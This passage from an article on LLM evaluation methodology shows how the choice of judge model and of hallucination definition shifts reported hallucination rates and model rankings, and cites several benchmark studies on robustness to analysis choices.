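The data from Valjakka and colleagues are enough for a small version of this analysis. The table groups the judges into hosted models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) and local models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B). Each range runs from the lowest to the highest hallucination rate that any judge in the group reported.

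| Labels | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Judges that ranked the models as people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45 | 38 | 51 | |
| Hosted judges, correctness | 43–47 | 35–38 | 46–59 | 4 of 4 |
| Hosted judges, faithfulness | 48–81 | 45–79 | 54–99 | 4 of 4 |
| Local judges, correctness | 21–47 | 22–33 | 13–45 | 0 of 3 |

With the hosted judges, the models rank in the same order under both definitions, and Gemma hallucinated least. But Mistral's rate could be anything from 46% to 99%, depending on the definition. These ranges show only how much the definition matters for these 300 questions, so they are not confidence intervals.

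Some published benchmarks do part of this. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, gives scores from several judges before and after disqualifying answers that don't properly address the request. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge scored eight models on six numerical scales, such as 0 to 5 and 0.3 to 0.7. After conversion to a common scale, average scores on one benchmark differed by up to about ten points, but the order of the models never changed.

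*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method more systematically to AI safety tests. It reports its main comparisons under 18 combinations of choices, such as which models to leave out and whether to drop unreadable answers or count them as unsafe. A further analysis covers 384 combinations but varies only nine of the 29 choices the researchers had listed.

Adding more rules doesn't always make the result more informative. *IPMAN* mentions a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, whose results seemed to show that research in the field was not robust. In the hallucination example, adding the local judges under the correctness definition would widen Llama's range from 43–47% to 21–47%, and the ranking would no longer be the same under every rule. Much of that change comes from one judge that missed most of the hallucinations. Researchers therefore need to check each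 judge against a few human labels before including it, and to choose the rules before they see which model scores better under each one.
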